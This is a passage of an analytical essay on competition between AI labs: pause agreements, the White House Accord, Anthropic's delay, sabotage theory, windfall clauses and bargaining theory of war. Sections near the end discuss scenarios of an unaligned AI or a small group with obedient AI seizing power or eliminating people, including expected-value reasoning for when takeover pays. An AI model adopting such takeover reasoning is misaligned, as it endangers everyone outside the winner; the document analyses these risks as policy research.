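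A lead removes the need for trust when a catastrophe would be very costly, but at moderate costs it prevents a joint pause that evenly matched countries could have agreed on. In the last row, the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, so it has little to gain from taking risks. It pauses even if its rival races, as long as a catastrophe costs more than about 1.4. The laggard's only real chance of winning is to race while the leader is being careful, and it gives up that chance only when the cost passes 3.6.

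Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a moratorium are not yet common but are becoming more so. They cite open letters, polls and government summits since 2023 as evidence of growing concern about losing control of AI. These are reasonable signs of a trend, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. The model's "pause" is also less than a ban, because a country that pauses can still win. The formulas therefore describe slow, perfectly safe development. A moratorium that left both countries without superintelligence would also deny them the benefits of superintelligence, so the leader would have more reason to object.

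A country that wanted to slow down alone would first need to know how much of its lead it could safely lose. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In Gan's model, the full common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff period, and a rule that can add no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, similarly concludes that making the risk very small would take many years and so probably requires an agreement with China.

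ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more optimistic view of slowing down without an agreement. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese labs, since they would have less to copy. Restraint by one country would then be less of a disadvantage than in a model with independent rivals, at least until the follower caught up.

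### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

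Under the one-page accord, each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that it has no penalties or means of enforcement and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use.

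It also doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to reduce danger only by making labs work harder on safety, and calculates that faster racing would cancel some of the benefit. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise the share used for capabilities from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share used for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

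Outside auditors could tell rivals whether a lab has really slowed down, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, though, and outsiders may learn little. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its AI was improving, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help competitors speed up. Proof that a lab has slowed down might reveal similar secrets, so even an honest lab has a reason to withhold it.

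### Anthropic's delay

Lab employees had already described the pressure not to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for such tools. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart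 (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay should set Anthropic's progress back by less than its full length, because smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted. A delay at one company does not stop the others. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, which could matter more than the delay itself.

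Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

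The training delay is weak evidence that labs can stop together. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 31%. A lab might accept that reduction for better security even if it expected no rival to follow. The delay does show that voluntary delays are sometimes possible despite competition.

Rivals also had little way to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when training began. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on October 26, which was more credible than a blog post because a false statement in a filing could bring legal penalties. But the filing did not let anyone check whether the delay continued.

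Amodei's wider position is less clear than his answer in January suggested. In the November essay, he argued for a slowdown but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes both statements). thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. The answer matters because if a lab would reject even a universal pause, better monitoring and more trust would not bring one about.

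### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Such a promise could make a close race less dangerous, because the leader would no longer have to cut safety to stay ahead of OpenAI.

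OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the condition. In November 2026, it was still releasing models to compete with Anthropic's. UA.News reported that, hours after Amodei's essay, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would be closer to a shared rule than to one lab giving up the race.

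It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. If it does, it can decide for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI for the promise to apply. A lab that wants to keep racing can always decide that its rival doesn't qualify, and it has more reason to do so when the prize is more valuable.

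## Setting a rival back instead of outrunning it

OpenAI's charter promised to help a careful rival that came close to AGI. A lab could instead try to slow that rival down. Economists call it sabotage when a competitor spends resources to set a rival back instead of moving itself forward. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give an example from the 1890s, when the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who did not have to sell anything. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel their orders.

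### Why a bigger prize invites sabotage

In 1989, Edward Lazear, who studied workers competing for promotion, became one of the first economists to add sabotage to contest theory. In his account, a contestant's benefit from sabotage is the increase in their chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between what winners and losers get. Suppose a lab could spend $5 billion disrupting a rival and raise its own chance of winning by two percentage points. If winning is worth $100 billion more than losing, the disruption is worth $2 billion, which is less than it costs, so the lab would not do it. If the gap is $1 trillion, the disruption is worth $20 billion, which is more than it costs.

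Heavier losses also widen the gap between winning and losing, so contestants have more reason to sabotage each other when losers expect to be conquered than when losers keep a profitable business.

Lazear suggested that employers narrow the pay gap between winners and losers, although their staff would then also work less hard. Less effort is a drawback for an employer, but it could be an advantage in an AI race if the lost effort would have gone into rushing.

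### Removing one rival among several

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, because harming one rival also helps all the others, who pay nothing for it. With N equal contestants, each has a 1/N chance of winning. If one of them knocks out another, its own chance rises to 1/(N−1), a gain of 1/(N(N−1)). Every other survivor gains the same amount. For a $1 trillion prize, the gains in billions of dollars are:

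| Contestants | Gain to the attacker | Gain to the other survivors together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 83 | 167 |
| 10 | 11 | 89 |

If there are three labs and knocking one out costs $200 billion, neither of the others would do it alone, although together they would gain $333 billion. If it costs $100 billion, either would be willing to pay, but each would rather leave it to the other.

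These figures assume that the survivors don't change their spending, but in a Tullock contest with m at 1, they would. A lab that removed its only rival would no longer need to race, so it would gain $750 billion instead of $500 billion. With more labs, the survivors would each spend more against one another, and the attacker's gain would fall to $139 billion with three labs and just over $2 billion with ten.

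Reducing the number of labs could therefore lead them to take more care over safety but also give them more reason to set each other back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms put more of their resources into safety when fewer of them compete. But going from ten equal labs to three makes knocking a rival out of the race worth 15 times as much, even without counting changes in spending.

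Deterring attacks also requires better policing when there are fewer labs. Suppose the only downside of an attack is that a lab loses any chance of the prize if the authorities catch it. An attack is then worthwhile unless they catch at least 1/N of attackers, where N is the number of labs. That is a tenth with ten labs, a third with three and half with two. Even perfect detection would not deter a lab that expected the courts to be unable to punish it once it had won.

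Some attacks hurt every rival at once, such as when a lab buys up scarce chips or lobbies for a rule that only it can easily meet. The lab then doesn't share the benefit with unharmed rivals, so having more contestants does less to deter these attacks.

### How sabotage uses up the prize

Sabotage can also use up the profit that a small number of contestants would otherwise keep. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, built on Konrad's model. Each player's performance is its effort divided by one plus the sabotage it suffers, and each act of sabotage hits all of its rivals equally. For a prize of 200 points, the formulas imply:

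| Players | Effort by each | Sabotage by each | Total spending | Total if sabotage were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 49 | 198 | 100 |
| 3 | 44 | 22 | 199 | 133 |
| 4 | 38 | 12 | 199 | 150 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 199 | 160 |

Two players who can compete only by working harder spend half the prize and keep the other half. If they can also sabotage each other, they spend almost the whole prize, and half of that spending goes to sabotage. With five players, sabotage makes up only about a fifth of the spending.

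### Why the strongest contestant attracts attacks

When contestants differ in strength, they also have to choose whom to attack. Kong-Pin Chen showed in 2003 that the most able contestants tend to suffer the most sabotage. If a contestant expects one rival to beat everyone else, harming the others won't help it win.

Suppose labs A, B and C have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of winning $1 trillion. If one drops out, the other two keep the same odds relative to each other. Removing a rival is then worth, in billions of dollars:

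| Attacker | Removes A | Removes B | Removes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 257 | 67 |
| B | 450 | – | 33 |
| C | 150 | 43 | – |

Each lab gains most by removing its strongest rival, so A is the best target for both B and C, and C is no one's best target. B has the strongest motive, because removing A would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 75%.

Most of the field evidence comes from sport, where referees record fouls. In judo world championships, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler, lower-ranked competitors used more illegal obstruction, and higher-ranked ones faced more of it. Studies of football and horse racing found more sabotage between closely matched contestants. Both patterns make sense if people attack whoever is keeping them from the prize, but only while an attack could still change the result.

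Contestants who expect attacks on the leader may try not to appear to be ahead. In a three-person experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, players who were ahead before the last round suffered more sabotage, and players who foresaw this worked less hard early on. Hiding the interim scores made them work harder again.

Hiding progress can keep AI labs racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can stop together only if each can see that the other has stopped, but a laggard could use the same information to choose whom to attack. Setting the leader back three months could also make the race more dangerous, even for the laggard, because in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

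### What people do in experiments

People do sabotage each other more when the prize is larger. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, divided 336 students into groups of four. In each group, one student acted as an employer and set the pay, and the other three competed for it over 30 rounds. In most versions of the game, each competitor could spend money on effort, which raised their own output, or on sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals.

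The employer could pay everyone the same or give the winner up to 192 units more than the losers. Each extra 100 units in the pay gap raised sabotage by about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 50, half as much as the theory predicted. It also raised effort by 11 points out of 100, while the theory predicted 29. Sabotage averaged 11.0 points when the winner got more and 5.7 points when pay was equal, even though students could gain nothing from it then.

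The ordinary instructions used neutral words and asked players to choose two numbers. When the instructions instead described a workplace and called one of the choices "sabotage", the average for that choice fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The new wording had less effect when unequal pay gave players something to win. Sabotage then fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

Letting the whole group exchange messages worked better and cut average sabotage to 4.4. Groups that could talk often settled on high, equal pay. But the benefit disappeared in the last round, when the players knew they wouldn't deal with each other again. The same could happen in an AI race that somebody could win for good, because it would also have a last round.

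The threat of revenge can restrain sabotage too, if victims know who harmed them. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) found that people sabotaged less often when they kept meeting the same rival. This may partly offset the greater temptation to sabotage in a race with few labs, since each is likely to meet the others again. But in another experiment in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey, revenge sometimes escalated into a spiral of destruction when players could retaliate against retaliation.

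Tests of Konrad's prediction that sabotage falls as the number of contestants grows have given mixed results. Stäbler analysed the choices of 195 people competing for a prize worth €18. Sabotage did fall as groups grew from two players to five, but less steeply than predicted, because pairs sabotaged less than the theory implied and larger groups sabotaged more. Spite may partly explain the excess in larger groups, since more spiteful players sabotaged more. Stäbler therefore advises against adding contestants as a way to limit sabotage.

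In *How many winners are good to have?*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) found that the number of contestants made almost no difference. Their theory predicted this, because sabotage in their game hit all opponents at once. Neither experiment let players single out one rival, so neither directly tests the free-rider problem a lab would face when considering an attack on another.

A field experiment with larger stakes supports Lazear's argument about the prize. In *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, Dugar and Kamei (2025) had 630 experienced vegetable packers in India pack tomatoes in groups of three. In most versions, each group shared 1,400 rupees. The most equal scheme gave the winner 600 rupees and the others 400 each. The least equal gave the winner 1,000 and the others 200 each. The local daily wage was about 400 to 600 rupees.

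In some groups, an outside expert judged the work, and nearly all the packers then preferred the more unequal of the two schemes they had tried. In others, the packers counted and rated each other's tomatoes, which let them cheat their rivals by reporting low numbers. They cheated much more when the pay gap was wide, and most then chose the more equal scheme, even in a version where the unequal one paid more in total. Contestants may therefore want a smaller prize for the winner if they expect rivals to sabotage them, although the stakes here were a day or two's wages, far smaller than those in AI.

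### What AI companies have done to each other

AI companies' known conduct towards each other ranges from ordinary competition to alleged theft. Much of it helps the company that does it as well as hurting its rival, so it is not pure sabotage.

Hiring a rival's staff is usually lawful, and California, where many of the labs are based, voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account, but it hired several OpenAI researchers that summer. In July, after OpenAI's plan to buy the coding company Windsurf fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in a $2.4 billion deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology.

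Companies can also refuse to deal with a rival or ask a government to restrict it. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. In March 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek to the White House as state-controlled and recommended restrictions on Chinese AI. Such lobbying is lawful and may reflect a real security concern as well as a commercial interest.

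Lawsuits can enforce a company's rights, but they also divert a rival's money and attention. In August 2025, xAI and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the two had unlawfully shut out competitors by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. In September, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied both claims. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed the trade-secret complaint because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

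Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, is harder to classify because it shrinks the rival's lead but leaves the rival's technology intact. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding had secretly worked with technology companies in China while employed at Google, but the verdict applied only to him and not to a rival lab.

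No AI company is publicly known to have used violence against another. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out, because a lab that had corrupted a rival's data or broken into its computers would try to hide it, and the victim might mistake the damage for an ordinary failure.

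## What the losers would keep

The more the losers expect to keep, the less reason they have to fight, so much depends on what a winner would leave them.

If the winner becomes a singleton in Bostrom's sense, the losers are everyone outside the winning group, not only the other labs. The winner then has four broad options:

| The winner's choice | What the losers keep | What the winner needs from them |
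|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone at monopoly prices | Their property and whatever they can still earn | Something to pay with |
| Share by contract | Their property and an agreed part of the gains | Their consent |
| Expropriate them | Whatever the winner leaves them | At most their work |
| Remove them | Nothing | Nothing |

A monopolist has to leave its customers slightly better off, or they would not buy. If an AI service saves a company $1 million a year, the company will pay anything up to that amount. The company's staff may still lose their jobs to the same AI, so being free to refuse the product does not guarantee anyone their old standard of living.

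### The case for trade

In his 2008 dispute with Yudkowsky over total war, Hanson based his case for trade on interdependence. A small tribe makes most of what it needs, while a modern firm buys almost everything. Hanson thought that people who imagine one group suddenly outgrowing the world economy forget how much that group would have to buy from others. A winner that attacked its suppliers would therefore hurt itself.

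Yudkowsky expected this dependence to shrink. Automating one step of a process helps little if people still do the others, because the whole process has to run at human speed. Automating the last step removes that limit, so the reward for replacing people is greatest when few of them remain. Hanson replied that automated producers could still specialise and trade with one another. They might, but this trade would do little for people who owned none of the producers.

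In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that even an AI with no concern for people would often leave them something. If people lose less by punishing theft than by allowing it, the AI does better to trade. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival that takes less. If it has no rivals, it can tax people, and it will do so if it is patient.

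Suppose a ruler could seize $100 billion from its subjects this year, but they would then produce so little that the ruler could take only $20 billion a year afterward. Taxing them instead would bring in $40 billion every year. At a discount rate of 10%, seizing everything is worth $300 billion and taxing is worth $440 billion. Seizing everything is worth more only if the ruler values a dollar next year at less than 75 cents today.

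Even a ruler with a single chance to steal cannot take goods that don't exist yet, and its subjects can limit production to what they need to live on until it pays them in advance. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome therefore requires a ruler that people can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future. The same reasoning applies to a human winner. Its subjects would survive, but if it taxed them, it would leave them only as much as served its own interests.

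### When the losers have nothing to sell

Thompson's argument works only if the losers produce something that the winner could not make more cheaply with the same land, energy and materials. Suppose the ruler collects $40 billion a year in taxes from its subjects, but its own machines could earn $60 billion a year from the resources the subjects use. The ruler would then gain $20 billion a year by taking those resources. Its patience would no longer protect the subjects, because a patient ruler cares more about that gain in every future year.

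Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep people useful. An AI that is better than people at everything might still leave them the simple work to save its computing power for harder work. But this depends on computing power being scarce. If the winner can turn the energy that sustains people into more computing power, it may prefer to do that.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) derives a limit on what the weaker side can secure through trade. A stronger side that doesn't care about the weaker one will give up at most the share of its output that depends on the weaker side's cooperation, plus the share that the weaker side could destroy in a conflict. Suppose the winner would lose 30% of its output if the losers stopped cooperating, and the losers could destroy another 10%. The winner would then leave them up to 40% of the world's resources. If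 the losers need 25% to live as well as they did before, a bargain that gives them this much is possible. If automation reduces each share to 5%, the limit falls to 10%, and no such bargain exists.

Mohseni writes mainly about AI systems with goals of their own, but if AI remains a tool, the stronger side is whoever controls it. The losers may not get a good bargain even when one is possible, because a strong bargainer need offer them only slightly more than they would have if talks failed. That may be less than they had before the race. Suppliers also lose their bargaining power if the winner can buy the same thing elsewhere, so the only maker of an essential machine could do well long after most workers had nothing to bargain with. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

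People who hope to live by selling handmade goods may find that buyers won't pay extra for them. *Creative destruction* (2026) tested this in an experimental market for games. Labelling a game as human-made did not raise what buyers would pay, and neither did telling them that their money would go to the person who made it. Games made entirely by AI outperformed those of both amateurs and professionals, even when buyers knew who or what had made them. The human producers had expected their games to sell better than the AI's. Buyers may care more about whether a person looks after their children or plays in a football match.

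A winner that sells to everyone also needs customers with money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that keep replacing workers who are also their customers. Each firm saves the wages, but its rivals bear part of the lost sales, so firms automate too much and harm owners as well as workers. More competition makes this worse. A monopolist would bear more of the lost sales itself, so it might automate less.

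But losing sales gives the winner little reason to keep supporting people whose work has no value. If the winner gives someone $100 and gets it back in exchange for goods, it has given the goods away. It gains from customers only while they own something it wants, such as land or minerals, and if it can ignore the law, it can take those without paying.

### Ten units or a thousand

In Yudkowsky's illustrative figures, an AI that has just gained a decisive lead gets 10 units of whatever it values by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 units by taking over. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If it would lose 1,000 units by failing, the chance would have to be just over 50%, so the threat of heavy punishment matters even when the gain from taking over is enormous.

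Yudkowsky restricted the comparison to an "unfriendly" AI, one that pursues something like making paperclips and gives no weight to people. The AI must also not have bound itself by an earlier treaty. Hanson accepted that an AI would fight instead of trading if it saw itself in a total war, but complained that Yudkowsky had not defined "unfriendly".

Most human winners would be more cautious, even if they were selfish. Suppose a gamble multiplies a contestant's wealth by 100 if it succeeds and divides it by 100 if it fails. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should accept at a 1% chance of success, while a person who values each doubling of wealth equally should refuse unless the chance is above 50%.

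In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky argued that a world without a singleton might be worse than one with a benign singleton. If many powers could attack one another, they would waste resources on defence and deterrence and race to grab whatever nobody yet owned. No one could reliably prevent atrocities inside another power's territory. If no AI could pull far enough ahead to become a singleton, he would have tried to create a constitutional order under majority control.

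The cost of defence has been moderate so far, at about 2.5% of world output in 2024. Many people would consider that a fair price for not having a single ruler. Yudkowsky was thinking of powers spread across many stars, whose defence costs could be far higher.

The commenter who preferred competing powers to any singleton expected that even a democratic singleton would eventually fall to a tyrant. Yudkowsky answered that power corrupts humans but need not corrupt a well-designed AI. He acknowledged that trusting the people who set it up was not a simple problem. If a company or government wins with an AI that merely obeys it, corruptible people remain in charge, so the commenter's objection still applies.

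### Whether a winner would want fewer people

Models in which the losers forfeit only their investment leave out the possibility that a small group deliberately uses AI it controls to try to kill everybody else. One argument for taking this possibility seriously is that more than eight billion people compete for limited resources, so a far smaller population might leave the survivors permanently better off. The survivors could avoid another such fight by agreeing to keep their numbers stable, and a small population might find its AI easier to govern. If this is right, self-interest could be a sufficient motive, without fanaticism.

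The argument rests on the assumption that other people's use of resources limits what the survivors can have. But a winner that can expropriate everyone already controls those resources, and killing people would free only what is needed to keep them alive. If they lived on 10% of the total, removing them would increase the winner's share from 90% to 100%, a gain of 11%. If AI made the economy ten times larger and their needs stayed the same, the gain would be about 1%. Land is harder to increase than output, so a winner that mainly wanted empty coastline would gain more. Mohseni points out that although growth reduces the share of resources needed to keep people alive, it gives an indifferent winner no reason to do so.

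The group's members would also have to trust each other. If they believed that a much smaller population was better, they would have the same reason to reduce their own numbers again. An agreed limit would help only if somebody enforced it, and whoever controlled the enforcing AI could break the agreement. A member who expected life afterwards to be twice as good would need to be more than 50% sure of surviving any later round, which would take a lot of trust in partners who had just killed almost everyone else.

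Any member could also warn the intended victims. If each of 100 members had a 3% chance of doing so, there would be about a 5% chance that all of them stayed silent. These problems offer less protection against one person with an obedient AI, because that person needs no partners.

The members' own values are probably the greatest obstacle. Nearly everyone has friends and relatives outside any small group, and much of what powerful people want, such as admiration or a place in history, requires other people. The games experiment doesn't contradict this, since someone can refuse to pay extra for a human-made game and still care whether its maker lives.

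The argument is therefore a poor prediction of what most AI developers would do, but rivals cannot be sure what a winner intends. A contestant who values survival 50 times as much as their business should fear a 2% chance of death as much as the certain loss of that business. Even a small suspicion that losing would mean death could therefore make the losers resist much harder than they would in an ordinary commercial race.

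### Sharing the prize in advance

Contestants could reduce these fears by agreeing on how to share the prize before anybody wins it. Under a windfall clause, AI companies would bind themselves to give away part of any extremely large profits. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked it out in detail and sketched a schedule that resembles income-tax bands:

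| Annual profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about 10% of them. Apple's profits in 2018 came to about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign because the promise costs little as long as a windfall is unlikely. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Signing would cost it an expected value of about $650 million in today's terms, which it might recover through easier hiring and better relations with governments. The expected cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so a company with a clear path to one has less reason to sign.

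The windfall clause was designed mainly to spread wealth, but it could also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds the clause to the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner must give away much of the prize to causes that its rivals also value, losing is less bad for them. This has the same effect as lower enmity and lets the leader be more careful.

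Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 1 and both firms value a donated prize at 60% of one they keep. Bova and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| Part of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging about 80% of the prize. Without the pledge, it could stay ahead only by accepting a 70% chance of disaster. If it valued a donated prize only 10% as much as one it kept, it would prefer to make no pledge.

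Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. If two moderately hostile firms must decide before they know who is ahead, they gain from pledging the whole prize as long as they value a donated prize at least about 58% as much as one they keep. With five firms and an enmity of 1, the threshold is about 7%. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no firm has to commit alone.

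The schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched is too mild to have much of this effect. A company earning 2% of world output would give away so little that the chance of disaster in the example would fall only from 70% to 68%. Even a company whose profits were half of world output would give away about 44% of them, and the chance would still be 56%.

A more basic problem is that the winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues found that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, but they would be more tempted to afterwards. Once its AI has proved safe, the winner in the example can keep the whole prize, worth 1, or honour an 80% pledge and end up with 0.68. If its rivals think it is only 50% likely to pay, they are no more reassured than they would be by a reliable pledge of 40%, and the chance of disaster is 58% instead of zero.

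O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that a company with such profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It might defeat any lawsuit, find a loophole, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested choosing courts with wide jurisdiction and giving the bodies that distribute the money an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures could work against a company that still obeys judges, but not against a singleton. Mohseni therefore recommends that people secure such commitments while they can still stop the stronger side.

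Owners can also change their minds long before anyone wins. In 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring, while it was still losing money.

Rivals could instead own parts of one another. Hanson listed this in 2008 as a reason that firms might mind less if others win. If each of two labs owned 30% of the other and one won a $1 trillion prize, the loser would get $300 billion and the winner's other shareholders would get $700 billion. The gap between winning and losing would fall from $1 trillion to $400 billion. Google already owns part of Anthropic, a competitor. Shares have an advantage over a pledge because the loser holds them before the race ends, but they too are worth nothing if the winner can ignore property law.

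## When fighting pays better than settling

Rivals who doubt that a winner would share the prize may consider fighting for it. But a fight destroys part of the prize. They could avoid that loss by settling, which means agreeing to divide the prize while knowing that either side could fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would ever go to war if some settlement would leave both better off.

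Suppose two sides can split $100 however they agree to. Either can instead start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Settling saves them the combined $40 that the war would cost.

Fearon concluded that two common explanations of war are incomplete. One is that both sides expect to gain more than they lose. In the example, both sides expect a net gain from war, yet both would do better to settle. The other is that no world government stops states from fighting. That explains why they can fight, but not why they would choose such a wasteful way to settle a dispute. Fearon proposed three better explanations: one side may know something the other doesn't, the sides may be unable to commit to a deal, or the thing they want may be impossible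 to divide.

### Hidden strength

Suppose two sides are competing for a $100 prize, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If both are certain that they will win, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split of the $100 can satisfy them both. A settlement is possible as long as neither side puts its own chance of winning above 70%. If the prize is $1,000 and the costs stay the same, that limit falls to 52%. A very large prize can therefore turn a slight disagreement about strength into a reason to fight, unless the damage from fighting grows with the prize.

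Rational rivals could correct such errors by comparing their strength, but a weak side gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong side may not want to reveal how it plans to win. Suppose one side has to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the $100 example. Its rival is either weak, with a 50% chance of winning a war, or strong, with an 80% chance. A weak rival will accept $30, but a strong one will insist on $60.

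Offering the rival $60 guarantees peace and leaves the first side with $40. Offering $30 leaves it with $70 if the rival is weak, but starts a war worth nothing to it on average if the rival is strong. If there is a 30% chance that the rival is strong, the low offer is worth $49 on average, so the first side will make it and accept a 30% risk of war. A strong rival can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak rival would say the same.

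*Causes of War*, a survey of this research by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), explains that the danger of war depends on what the rivals hide. If they hide only how much a war would cost them, they can divide the prize in proportion to their strength, so that each gets what it would win on average from a war without paying for one. If they hide their strength, there may be no split that every possible rival would accept. For example, if both sides might be strong enough to expect $60 from a war, a split that was sure to satisfy them would have to give out $120 in total.

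Frontier labs keep their best models private for a time, so they may well misjudge one another's strength. But such misjudgment is a better explanation for why wars start than for why they last. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, point to long civil wars in Colombia and Angola, where the two sides kept fighting even after they had had years to learn each other's strength.

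Bargaining can also fail if each side tries to commit itself before the other does. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Ohio Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France both sent expeditions and built forts to strengthen their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither could find a way to back down.

### Why a winner-takes-all prize is hard to share

Rivals may be able to settle even when only one of them can win the prize. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of the three explanations for war, because states can pay each other in money or land, or trade concessions on different issues. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

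Monopoly profits are easy to divide because they are money, but supreme power is harder to divide because only one authority can be at the top. Rivals could in principle share control of that authority, since Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic republic, or they could toss a coin for it. But whoever ended up in charge could ignore the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström cite a similar point by the political scientist Robert Powell, that the sides may have no way to bind themselves to accept the result of a coin toss.

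The main obstacle to sharing a winner-takes-all prize is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting, but the bargain fails because one of them will later gain the power to break it. The same problem can arise before anyone has won, if one side expects to become much stronger than the other.

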